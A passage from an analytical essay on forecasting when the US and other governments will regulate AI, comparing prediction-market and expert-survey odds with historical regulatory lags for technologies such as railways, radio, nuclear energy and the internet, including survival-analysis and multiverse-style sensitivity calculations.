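If "by 2028" means before 2028 starts, the first five questions have the same deadline. Traders thought testing rules were much more likely than licences, which makes sense because a government can require tests without having the power to refuse permission. The 23 per cent in the last row is compatible with the 82 per cent for testing rules, because the last question allowed a year less and applied stricter criteria.

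The probability on Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* had fallen to 44 per cent by April 2026. The question resolves Yes if the US "creates a policy" that requires a licence for models above some level of capability or computing power. The policy need not be a statute. If officials kept stopping companies from releasing models without government approval, traders could argue about whether an unwritten rule counted as a policy and whether approval to release a model counted as a licence to develop one.

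The low figure for an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is partly due to an odd test. Under Manifold's *Will a regulatory body modeled on the FDA regulate AI*, a body specifically for AI counts if at least two mainstream media outlets call it an "FDA for AI" or something similar. Traders therefore had to predict press coverage as well as government action. A weak agency with some regulatory role could count with that label, while a powerful licensing agency would not if journalists compared it with the nuclear regulator instead.

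Manifold's market *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* offers an even cleaner comparison, because it lists several laws with the same deadline, 3 January 2027. Traders gave a 71 per cent chance to restrictions on deepfakes of real people, 66 per cent to those on pornographic deepfakes, and 26 per cent to those on models above a certain size or computing power. These prices apparently predate the Take It Down Act, which would have settled the pornography option. With only 18 traders the exact figures mean little, but the 45-point gap between the first and last options is large, and neither news nor the deadline can explain it.

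Another Manifold question, at 24 per cent in March 2026, was about a federal law that would override state AI rules. It would resolve Yes whether or not the law replaced them with federal rules, so someone who counted it as a forecast of regulation could be counting deregulation.

Most people have had to use whatever wording the sites offered. Alexander complains that prediction markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. A researcher could therefore give one such system a dozen versions of the same question on the same day, changing only the response event.

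### What the experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth in a series of surveys, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, also gave 50 per cent by 2030.

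These figures are not comparable with the market odds on an American law. The survey question covers three jurisdictions, and action by any one of them would satisfy it, even without new legislation. But most AI laws would not satisfy it, because they require reports, labels or tests without stopping any model's release.

Two days after the survey closed, the government issued its directive against Anthropic. The institute ruled that this did not count because the models were already out; Fable 5 had been public for three days. The same directive a week earlier, before Fable 5's release, could have settled the question.

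OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, at officials' request, is harder to classify. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* calls this the government's "decision to restrict access", and OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) also describes it as a restriction. If a request that a company dares not refuse counts as a restriction, then an event that the median expert gave a one in four chance of happening by 2028 happened sixteen days after the survey closed. The institute said it would watch the case.

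In mid-June, Manifold's market *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release* gave only a 20 per cent chance of this happening in 2026. Its wording required "demands" from the government, so the same dispute arises over whether a request counts.

Questions on export controls are also hard to settle. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) excluded controls limited to a single country or entity, such as an order to one company. Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models* stood at 77 per cent while one trader argued that it should already have resolved Yes. The trader cited a Commerce Department licence requirement, apparently the one issued in January 2025. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule, so the answer depends on whether issuing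 a rule counts as implementing it.

Some surveys avoid these disputes by not asking about a specific event. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, almost all the foreign policy experts agreed in July 2026 that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. Nobody can turn that opinion into a date or later check whether it was right.

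### Forecasts that news has overtaken

All the 2026 probabilities above date from July or earlier. Everett and Gold (2026) write in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. The White House's accord with leading companies that month was voluntary, so it would not satisfy the Metaculus criteria. By 5 December, Congress had less than four weeks left to pass a law that would count for 2026.

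The elections matter more for later deadlines. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that members of the new Congress are keen to pass strict AI rules but may face a presidential veto. Londono works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and favours light rules. The new Congress starts in January 2027, so the election results could raise the odds of a licence by 2028 without changing the forecasts for questions that expire in December.

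### Do these forecasters use historical lags?

These forecasters rarely cite historical lags as reasons. In the institute's survey, people who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model and the enforcement powers that the EU would gain in August 2026. Those who expected a late one argued that voluntary restraint by companies would make state action unnecessary, and that governments typically regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it. This last argument draws on past practice, but it concerns the kind of rule governments choose, not how long they take.

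The market traders relied on bills, White House statements and the calendar. The automated trader who doubted the Mythos question reasoned that an agency could finish a rule by December only if it had published a draft for comment by mid-June. Octagon AI's machine-written analysis did use precedents, but its reference class was bills and crises that Congress dealt with, not technologies. Its examples included the final votes on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and the hearings that followed the SolarWinds hack of 2020.

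This is a sensible choice when the deadline is months away. If we make the crude assumption that the chance of a first response is the same every year, a median lag of 57 years, the American wait for a national railway regulator, implies a chance of about 1 per cent in any one year. The 7-year wait for a broadcasting regulator implies about 9 per cent. For a 2026 forecast, knowing whether a bill has left committee is far more useful than knowing which lag fits AI better.

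Lags could be more useful for forecasts that run into the 2030s, because nobody can consult the legislative calendar that far ahead. Counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the median expert's dates of 2028, 2030 and 2034 are lags of 6, 8 and 12 years. Britain passed its first statutes on aviation and radio after 8 years, but the match is probably a coincidence, since the survey question concerns a different kind of act in any of three jurisdictions.

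Forecasters who do well on AI's technical progress may have no advantage in forecasting when AI gets governed. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that many methods for predicting technical progress either can't be applied to political change or give the wrong answer. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that mostly held up on technical matters but not on political ones.

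## Which technologies belong in the comparison?

Writers discussing how long governments take to regulate a technology often cite railways, radio, aviation, nuclear energy, genetic engineering and the internet. They mostly choose technologies with a law, treaty or agency that people remember, so forecasts based on this list have the same selection bias.

### How technologies get onto the list

Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, says he studied nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance for AI. That suited his purpose of comparing models of governance. It would be a poor way to choose cases for measuring delay, because it leaves out technologies that nobody governs, which offer no model to copy.

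Some technologies failed before any legislature considered regulating them. From 1906 the telharmonium sent electrically generated music over telephone wires to hotels and restaurants in New York, and its makers were bankrupt within a decade. Existing law covered other technologies. In 1880, for example, a British court ruled that the telegraph laws applied to telephone calls. Many more, like the electric can opener, never needed a statute.

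Leaving these out makes governments look faster than they are. Fame may also bias the list the other way, since historians write more about a fifty-year fight over railway rates than about a rule an agency quietly adopted in a technology's second year. The first bias is probably larger, but nobody has a full list of technologies to check this against.

The bias also matters more when a government may never act. The United States, for example, may never pass a comprehensive AI law, and a list of only regulated technologies rules out that possibility. Technologies that were never regulated are less relevant if a government is certain to act eventually and the only question is when.

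Authors who choose their cases carefully can still end up with completely different lists. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews three books for what past technologies might teach about AI. Verity Harding's covers the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the internet. Waqar Zaidi's covers aviation and atomic energy, and Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's covers a thousand years of technology. Harding's and Zaidi's books have no technology in common. Chesterman calls Harding's decision to start at the Second World War "somewhat arbitrary". He also finds her examples curious choices for an argument about public participation, partly because private interests now drive space exploration.

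Harding's cases look fairly quick. Governments agreed on the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, ten years after the first satellite, and Britain passed its law on IVF and embryo research in 1990, twelve years after the first IVF birth. Zaidi's book is about campaigns to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. Neither succeeded, so these cases have no completion date. Harding wanted to show that democracies can shape a technology, and Zaidi was studying a movement that failed, so neither list was meant to show how long governments usually take.

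### What makes a technology similar to AI?

Writers who defend their choice of cases usually point to whether inspectors can monitor something physical, how much it costs to enter the field, whether people agree on the danger, how widely the technology is used, and whether the state or private companies developed it. Vermeer rated his four technologies on some of these features.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
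|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The ratings for genetic engineering describe the period around the 1975 Asilomar conference, and Vermeer warns that both the technology and its threats have changed since.

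No two technologies in the table have the same ratings, so it can't show whether similar technologies have similar lags. The individual features don't predict the lags well either. Nuclear technology and genetic engineering are both dangerous and depend on physical materials, yet Congress took almost four decades longer to pass a statute on genetic engineering. The internet is the only one of the four rated as posing no security or safety risk, and Congress legislated on it within a year of the public backbone closing. Vermeer chose the features to work out what form of governance would suit AI, not to predict when governance would arrive.

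The choice of feature also tends to determine what counts as a response. A forecaster who looks for technologies as widely used as AI will pick electricity and the internet, which governments have mostly regulated one use at a time, so a comprehensive law may never come. One who looks for technologies as dangerous as AI might become will pick weapons, for which the obvious response is a treaty. Their forecasts for AI could differ by decades even if they agree on every historical date.

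Whether the state or private companies developed a technology is more obviously connected to when it gets governed, because a government can attach conditions to work it pays for. AI is closer to railways and electricity than to nuclear energy in this respect, because mainly private companies developed it.

### Four technologies and three kinds of AI

Vermeer declines to pick one best match, writing that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them." He describes three ways AI might turn out. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, he would borrow from nuclear governance, perhaps including an international agency. If it poses little risk, he would follow the internet and leave most standards to private bodies. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the model of genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted institutions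 agreed on the rules. In that case, he also warns against repeating the American attempt to control encryption.

This is a sensible way to think about what rules AI might need, but it doesn't narrow down when they will arrive. In all three scenarios, the matching technology's lag can be under five years or over thirty, depending on which event counts as the response.

The criteria also fit technologies that are not on the list. Vermeer notes in a footnote that the features of his first scenario could also describe automated vehicles, but he leaves them for future work. Anyone using his criteria to build a reference class would have to include them.

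### What writers use the nuclear analogy for

Nuclear technology is probably the most common comparison in research on governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. They fall into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that they matter less than critics think, because many authors aren't looking for a template. Some borrow concepts, as one group did when it adapted mutually assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed, into a theory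 in which rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

Other authors use nuclear history as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and some authors conclude that rivals will also reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Others find hope in the plan because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of their most powerful technology.

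The argument that the analogy is useful is persuasive for these purposes, although the review's selection rules favored that conclusion. Hatz included only works that engaged closely with the nuclear record and made recommendations for AI, which would have excluded an author who studied that record and found nothing to recommend.

None of these uses makes nuclear energy a good case for estimating a lag, because a lag is informative only if the circumstances were similar. A failed plan can be a valuable warning because the circumstances were different. Hatz also notes that authors mean different things by "nuclear". Early works are mostly about the 1940s, while recent ones often cover later safety rules and arms control treaties, so a forecaster who adds "nuclear energy" to a list also has to choose a period.

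### Electricity or weapons?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject comparisons that treat AI as a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed society. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. A review in the law journal Jotwell predicted that the phrase "normal technology" would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

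Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons instead. He uses his own judgement to rate them on eight dimensions, including how easily inspectors can verify an agreement and whether countries have substitutes for the technology. He rates AI as harder to control than the weapons on most dimensions. He thinks the main obstacle is that civilian and military AI can't be separated, so restricting one would mean restricting the other.

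Weapons have not always been governed quickly. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915. A treaty banned their use 10 years later, but a comprehensive convention came only 78 years after that first use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first use of nuclear weapons. Dasdan warns against comparing these periods with AI's, because they are the times that treaties actually took, while the time available for governing transformative AI is a conjecture about a period that has not yet ended.

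The two sides are also partly discussing different things. Dasdan considers only systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe current AI and what they expect to follow from it. They mainly disagree about whether AI will become a highly autonomous, superintelligent agent. No list of past technologies can settle that, so a forecaster needs an inside view of AI before choosing the reference class for an outside view. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and suggests that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, in which case it may have no reference class.

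### Electricity, encryption and cryptocurrency

Electricity is an obvious addition because, like AI, it has a wide range of uses. Central power stations in London and New York began selling electricity in 1882. That August, Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act, which set terms for supply companies and let local authorities buy them out after 21 years. *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022) traces Britain's wiring rules to the same year, when a society of engineers drew up a code to prevent fires.

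American cities and insurers acted on electrical safety long before Congress. New York's fire insurers issued standards in 1881 and offered cheaper insurance to buildings that met them. After overhead wires electrocuted a lineman above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan, the city forced companies to bury their cables. Clarke and Cooke report that candles and gas lamps lit most of the city's New Year celebrations in 1889 because so much of the electricity supply was off.

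Congress created the Federal Power Commission in 1920, mainly to license hydroelectric dams. In 1935 the Public Utility Holding Company Act broke up the giant electricity groups, according to an article on interest.co.nz that compares them with today's AI companies.

Clarke and Cooke spent about two weeks on their research, and Clarke thought it more likely than not that the post contained an important error. It appears to contain one, since it dates central public ownership of electricity distribution in Britain to around 1928, but Parliament nationalised the industry in 1947. Lists of historical lags often rest on secondary accounts like this one, so some of the disagreement between the lists may come from simple mistakes.

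Encryption would add a very different case. Until the 1970s, it was almost entirely a government activity. In 1976 academics published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research, as Vermeer recounts. It then warned an engineering society that a conference on cryptography would violate arms-export rules. In 1979 the agency opened talks with academics, who accepted a limited security review of their work.

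For the next two decades the government classed strong encryption products as munitions. Companies could generally export encryption products only if the encryption was weak enough or a spare key was available for authorised requests. The agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to depend on encryption. A 1996 National Academies report found that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks. Court cases and legislation weakened the controls, and the government lifted most of them in 2000.

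Arms-export rules already covered encryption equipment in 1976, so the lag to the first control is zero or negative. Counting only first responses would therefore record encryption as a quick success, no matter how long the controls lasted. A better record would also include how long each rule stayed in force, which was more than 24 years for these controls and 18 days for the export directive on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Even the end date can mislead, because a rule's effects can outlast it. Vermeer notes that weak "export-grade" encryption survived in technical standards and was implicated in security flaws that researchers discovered as late as 2023.

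Cryptocurrency is a useful recent case because, like most frontier AI, it is software that spread without government funding. The Bitcoin network started in January 2009. In 2013 the US Treasury announced that exchanges had to follow existing rules against money laundering. In 2021 Congress imposed tax-reporting duties on cryptocurrency brokers as part of an infrastructure law. In 2025 it passed a law on stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value. The European Union adopted a much broader regulation in 2023.

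| Technology and starting event | Response event | Where | Year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, public supply in 1882 | Electric Lighting Act | Britain | 1882 | 0 |
| Electricity, public supply in 1882 | Federal Power Commission | United States | 1920 | 38 |
| Electricity, public supply in 1882 | Public Utility Holding Company Act | United States | 1935 | 53 |
| Encryption, public-key idea in 1976 | Arms-export controls | United States | already in force | 0 or less |
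| Cryptocurrency, Bitcoin in 2009 | Money-laundering guidance | United States | 2013 | 4 |
| Cryptocurrency, Bitcoin in 2009 | Tax-reporting duties | United States | 2021 | 12 |
| Cryptocurrency, Bitcoin in 2009 | Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation | European Union | 2023 | 14 |
| Cryptocurrency, Bitcoin in 2009 | Stablecoin law | United States | 2025 | 16 |

On a list of American responses to new technologies, electricity would be a slow case and cryptocurrency a middling one. Encryption would be one of the fastest if applying older law to it counts as a response. If only a statute written specifically for encryption counts, it would more likely be a censored case, with about 50 years elapsed and no such statute yet.

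### Are the lags getting shorter?

Governments may respond faster to new technologies than they used to. They now have permanent agencies and earlier laws to copy, as Congress copied its railway regulator when it dealt with broadcasting. If the lag before regulation has been shrinking, a forecaster should give recent technologies more weight than railways. But Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that the institutions overseeing technology were slowing down.

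A simple comparison of old and new lags can't settle this, because it will show a decline even if nothing has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in every era half of all technologies are regulated by law 10 years after they appear and the other half after 40 years. The average lag for technologies that appeared in 1900 is 25 years. For those that appeared in 2000, the average as of 2026 is 10 years, because the slower half is still unregulated and can't be counted yet.

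A fairer test uses a deadline that both old and new technologies have had time to meet. One such test is whether the United States had a federal statute regulating a technology within ten years of its first public use. Of four technologies from before the Second World War, broadcasting passes because the Radio Act of 1912 already covered it, while railways, electricity and aviation fail. Of five later ones, nuclear power and the internet pass, while genetic engineering, public-key encryption and cryptocurrency fail.

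The share therefore rises from one in four to two in five, which is very weak evidence of a trend. Counting the internet's ten years from the ARPANET in 1969, instead of from the closure of the public backbone in 1995, would lower the later share to one in five and reverse the trend.

AI has to be left out of this test for now, although the Take It Down Act came within three years of ChatGPT's release. The ten years are not yet up, so a technology as new as AI could be counted only if it had already passed the test. Including it would bring back the bias that the deadline was meant to remove.

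### Reference class tennis

Forecasters use the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that suits its own conclusion. Electricity, for example, has been used on both sides of the debate over regulating AI. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia argues that industrial countries never comprehensively regulated electricity as a technology, and would have been foolish to do so. At a Harvard conference on AI, the law professor Noah Feldman cited electricity to argue the opposite, that regulation doesn't prevent growth (Fortune, 2024). Both can find support in the record, since no single law covered everything people did with electricity, but Britain eventually took its whole supply industry into public ownership.

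Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) blames part of the problem on the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists the things people had come to call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people were trusting the other methods because of the good reputation that reference class forecasting had earned on questions with many similar past cases.

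Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term "outside view" and naming the actual method. He keeps "reference class forecasting" for large sets of closely similar cases and calls the rest analogy, which is "like a reference class but with lower standards". By this standard, nearly every historical comparison with AI regulation is an analogy, even one that takes the median of six technologies. He also quotes someone who argued that outside views were necessary because nobody had ever seen AI rise rapidly to superhuman ability. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the method works best when there is plenty of past experience.

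In a critical review posted beneath the essay, a reader replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful distinction, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder advice "very sensible" but stood by the stronger version. They disagreed mainly about whether banning the phrase had helped or harmed conversations, and neither had data on that.

Naming a reference class makes a forecast easier to check, but it doesn't make the forecast right. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* complains that people use poor reference classes because they can't find better ones, as if having a class were itself an argument. A general claim that governments are slow leaves little to check, but if a forecaster says that governments took a median of 30 years to regulate a named set of technologies, a critic can correct a date, add a missing case or dispute which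 event counts as the government's response.

Publishing a rule for membership constrains the forecaster more than publishing only a list. The rule "technologies that private companies sold to the public as a network service", for example, would admit railways, electricity, telephones, broadcasting and the internet, and exclude nuclear weapons and gene cloning. It would also require the forecaster to include any network service that never prompted a law. Ideally the forecaster would write the rule before looking up the lags, but anyone who works on this subject already knows that Congress acted within a year of Hiroshima and took decades to regulate the railways. They can write a neutral-sounding rule that gives the answer they want, and a reader can detect this only by comparing the results of other reasonable rules.

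## How far does the forecast move when the choices are varied together?

A forecaster can see how the choices interact by taking a few technologies, fixing the dates for each, and calculating every forecast that follows. The illustration below uses American dates for five technologies and does not come from a published study.

| Technology | Invention | Public use | First statute | Dedicated regulator |
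|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1804 | 1830 | 1887 | 1887 |
| Radio | 1896 | 1920 | 1910 | 1927 |
| Nuclear energy | 1938 | 1957 | 1946 | 1946 |
| Genetic engineering | 1973 | 1982 | 2016 | none |
| Internet | 1969 | 1995 | 1996 | none |

Subtracting the starting years from the response years gives four sets of lags. "More than" marks a case that was still censored in December 2026.

| Technology | Invention to statute | Public use to statute | Invention to regulator | Public use to regulator |
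|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 83 | 57 | 83 | 57 |
| Radio | 14 | −10 | 31 | 7 |
| Nuclear energy | 8 | −11 | 8 | −11 |
| Genetic engineering | 43 | 34 | more than 53 | more than 44 |
| Internet | 27 | 1 | more than 57 | more than 31 |
| Median | 27 | 1 | see below | see below |

The median lag to a first statute is 27 years from invention and 1 year from public use. Several of the dates are debatable, but most of the disputes don't affect these medians. The radio law of 1910 put no duties on broadcasters, so 1912 is a better year for measuring the lag from public use. One could also date nuclear energy from the first reactor in 1942, or count the livestock law of 1873 as the first railway statute. All three changes together leave the medians at 27 years and 1 year.

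The internet's date affects the forecast much more, because the internet is the middle case in both columns. If the 1996 law doesn't count because its lasting effect was to protect online companies, the first statute dates from 1998 and the medians for all five technologies become 29 and 3.

### From a lag to a date

A lag should be added to the same kind of event it was counted from, whether invention or first public use. A 27-year lag from invention gives 1983 if AI's invention is dated to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and 2039 if it is dated to AlexNet in 2012. A 1-year lag from public use gives 2023, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

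If the Take It Down Act of 2025 counts as the first AI statute, the 1983 forecast was 42 years too early, the 2023 forecast was two years too early, and the 2039 forecast was 14 years too late. If the Act doesn't count, the errors in the first two forecasts are larger and still growing, and the 2039 forecast could still be right.

Adding the 27 years to ChatGPT's release would give 2049, but only by treating a product launch as an invention.

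### Changing the list of technologies

Removing one technology at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Technology left out | Median from invention | Median from public use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 1 |
| Railways | 20.5 | −4.5 |
| Radio | 35 | 17.5 |
| Nuclear energy | 35 | 17.5 |
| Genetic engineering | 20.5 | −4.5 |
| Internet | 28.5 | 12 |

When lags are measured from invention, leaving out any one technology moves the median by at most 8 years. Because this is a median, leaving out railways, which have by far the longest lag, has the same effect as leaving out genetic engineering. The median lag from public use is less stable and can move by more than 16 years, because the lags on either side of it in the sorted list are far away, at −10 and 34 years.

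Adding technologies can change the forecast more than removing them. Electricity got its first federal regulator 38 years after public supply began, cryptocurrency got its first statute after 12 years, and public-key encryption has gone about 50 years without a statute of its own. Adding these three raises the median lag after public use from 1 year to 23 and moves the forecast for AI from 2023 to 2045. The original five look fairly robust mainly because removing cases from a list can't show the effect of cases it left out.

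Five cases also give only a rough estimate of the typical lag, even if the list is fair. If they were random draws from a large population of technologies, each would have an even chance of falling above the population's median lag, so all five would fall on the same side of it one time in 16. The median would therefore lie between the shortest and longest observed lags about 94 per cent of the time. Measured from invention, that range is 8 to 83 years.

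### What to do with unfinished cases

Two of the five technologies still have no dedicated regulator more than 50 years after they were invented. Dropping them is the simplest way to calculate a median, but it excludes these long lags. The remaining lags from invention are 8, 31 and 83 years, which give a median of 31.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, keeps unfinished cases for as long as they provide information. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the logic. To be without an event after 45 days, a patient must first get through 36 days without one and then get through the next nine. The method estimates the chance of passing each stage and multiplies them:

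share still waiting = previous share × (1 − events at this time ÷ cases still under observation)

Here an "event" is the creation of a dedicated regulator.

| Years after invention | What happens | Cases under observation | Calculation | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nuclear energy gets a regulator | 5 | 100% × 4/5 | 80% |
| 31 | Radio gets a regulator | 4 | 80% × 3/4 | 60% |
| 53 | Genetic engineering's record ends | 3 | no event | 60% |
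| 57 | The internet's record ends | 2 | no event | 60% |
| 83 | Railways get a regulator | 1 | 60% × 0/1 | 0% |

The median is the time at which the share of cases still waiting falls to half or below. That share stays at 60 per cent until year 83 and then drops to zero, so the estimated median is 83 years. Keeping the two unfinished cases adds 52 years to the estimate.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 83 years is less certain than the method makes it look, because it is the highest median the record allows. The median of these five lags must be more than 53 years, because only two technologies got a regulator sooner. It can't exceed 83, because by then railways had one too. If Congress created regulators for genetic engineering and the internet in 2027, their lags would be 54 and 58 years and the median would be 54. The estimate of 83 is correct only if genetic engineering still has no regulator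 in 2056 and the internet has none in 2052.

Clark and colleagues, whose examples include a study of 825 women with ovarian cancer, warn that estimates are often very uncertain at the end of the curve, where few patients remain. The last drop in the technology curve depends on railways alone, and without them the curve would never fall below 50 per cent. Even at year 31, a standard margin of error around the 60 per cent estimate is about 43 percentage points either way, which puts the upper limit above 100 per cent.

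The method also assumes that censoring is uninformative, meaning that a case whose record ends is as likely to have the event later as a similar case still under observation. This assumption is doubtful for genetic engineering, because existing agencies already share the work, so Congress has less need to create a new regulator.

Counting from public use gives the same pattern. The median is 7 years without the unfinished cases and 57 years with them. Including them would move the forecast date for a dedicated AI regulator from 2029 to 2079.

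### Taking account of the years already passed

A forecast made in December 2026 should account for the time that has already passed since ChatGPT's release. If no AI statute so far counts, AI's lag is already more than four years, which rules out the lags from public use of nuclear energy (−11 years), broadcasting (−10) and the internet (1). Only genetic engineering at 34 years and railways at 57 remain. They point to 2056 and 2079, with a midpoint of about 2068.

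The same step changes the forecasts based on invention. Fourteen years after AlexNet, the remaining lags are 27, 43 and 83 years. Their median is 43, which moves the forecast from 2039 to 2055. Seventy years after Dartmouth, only the lag for railways remains, which moves the forecast from 1983 to 2039.

| AI's starting event | Forecast ignoring the wait so far | Forecast given no statute by December 2026 |
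|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 1956 | 1983 | 2039 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2039 | 2055 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2023 | about 2068 |

Conditioning on the wait moves the ChatGPT forecast by 45 years, more than any change to the list of technologies did. It also turns the forecast with the shortest lag into the one with the latest date. This happens because some laws were passed before or almost immediately after public use began, while the rest took a generation or more. Once the first group is ruled out, no remaining lag falls between 4 and 34 years.

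The calculation doesn't rule out a federal AI statute before 2056. The list has only five technologies, so a gap in it is weak evidence about what Congress can do in those years. Adding cryptocurrency, with its 12-year lag, would put a case in the gap, at 2034. The calculation does show that anyone who rejects all existing AI statutes can't keep using a median of 1 year, because that median came mostly from cases that AI no longer resembles.

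### All the combinations

The dates for a first statute and a dedicated regulator can now go in one grid. These figures ignore the wait so far.

| Response event | From Dartmouth (1956) | From AlexNet (2012) | From ChatGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statute | 1983 | 2039 | 2023 |
| Dedicated regulator, unfinished cases dropped | 1987 | 2043 | 2029 |
| Dedicated regulator, unfinished cases kept | 2039 | 2095 | 2079 |

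The forecasts range from 1983 to 2095, though all use the same five technologies in one country. Two changes tie for the largest effect. Dating the start of AI to 2012 instead of 1956 moves every forecast by 56 years. Forecasting a dedicated regulator instead of a first statute does the same if the unfinished cases are included.

The response event is the more important of the two choices in practice. A forecaster can reasonably reject 1956 as too early, but people want to forecast both the statute and the regulator. Dropping the unfinished cases hides the importance of this choice. It removes the technologies that got a statute but no regulator, so the regulator seems to arrive only 4 to 6 years after the statute.

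Starting the count from ChatGPT instead of AlexNet has a smaller effect. The start is ten years later, but the lags measured from public use are 24 to 26 years shorter, so the forecast moves 14 to 16 years earlier.

### Reporting every reasonable version

Some researchers who face the same difficulty when analysing data report the results of all the reasonable versions together. The statistician Andrew Gelman and three psychologists introduced the term "multiverse analysis" for this approach in 2016. They re-examined a study that had linked women's fertility to their religious and political views, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Different reasonable choices about how to define fertility and relationship status, and which women to exclude, gave 120 versions of the first data set. Only seven produced a statistically significant result for religiosity.

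*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a similar method with three steps. The researcher first lists every specification that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't merely repeat another. The researcher then charts all the results in order of size, with the choices behind each one underneath, and finally tests whether the results as a whole could be due to chance.

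Their first example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They ran 1,728 specifications. Almost all pointed in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. When they shuffled the names among the hurricanes at random, 85 per cent of the shuffled data sets produced at least 37 significant results, so chance alone would often produce a finding as strong as the original.

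The first two steps suit regulatory lags well. The grid above is a small multiverse, and it shows which choices matter. The third step does not work here, because regulatory lags have no equivalent of a hurricane's name to shuffle and there is no claimed effect to test. Running more specifications also cannot make up for having few cases. Leaving out each technology in turn would expand the nine forecasts to 54, but all of them would still depend on the same 18 dates.

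Readers of a long list of results may also treat the most frequent one as the most likely. Two of the nine forecasts in the grid are 2039, but this is a coincidence. One adds the 83-year railway lag to Dartmouth, the other adds the internet's 27 years to AlexNet, and they concern different response events. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. They describe an alternative reading in which every result from a justified specification counts only as possible, however often it appears, though they admit that most researchers find this unattractive.

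They also argue that a multiverse can't answer a question unless all its analyses address that question. They cite a large set of political science results whose variation mostly disappeared once a critic specified the question and removed the models that didn't address it. The spread of forecasts here shrinks in the same way. The full grid spans 112 years. Limiting it to first statutes cuts the span to 56, and also rejecting 1956 as a starting date leaves two forecasts, 2023 and 2039, which are 16 years apart. But this range doesn't include the uncertainty from having only five cases, and 2023 has already passed.

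*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for deciding which specifications belong together. A specification is defensible if a researcher could justify it as the only analysis. Two specifications are equivalent if a researcher could reasonably swap one for the other. Dating the start of nuclear energy to 1938 or to 1942 is nearly equivalent, since both dates mark first demonstrations of the technology. A first statute and a dedicated regulator are both defensible response events, but they aren't equivalent. Invention and public use are harder to judge, so reporting their results separately is safer.

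### An earlier attempt to combine reference classes

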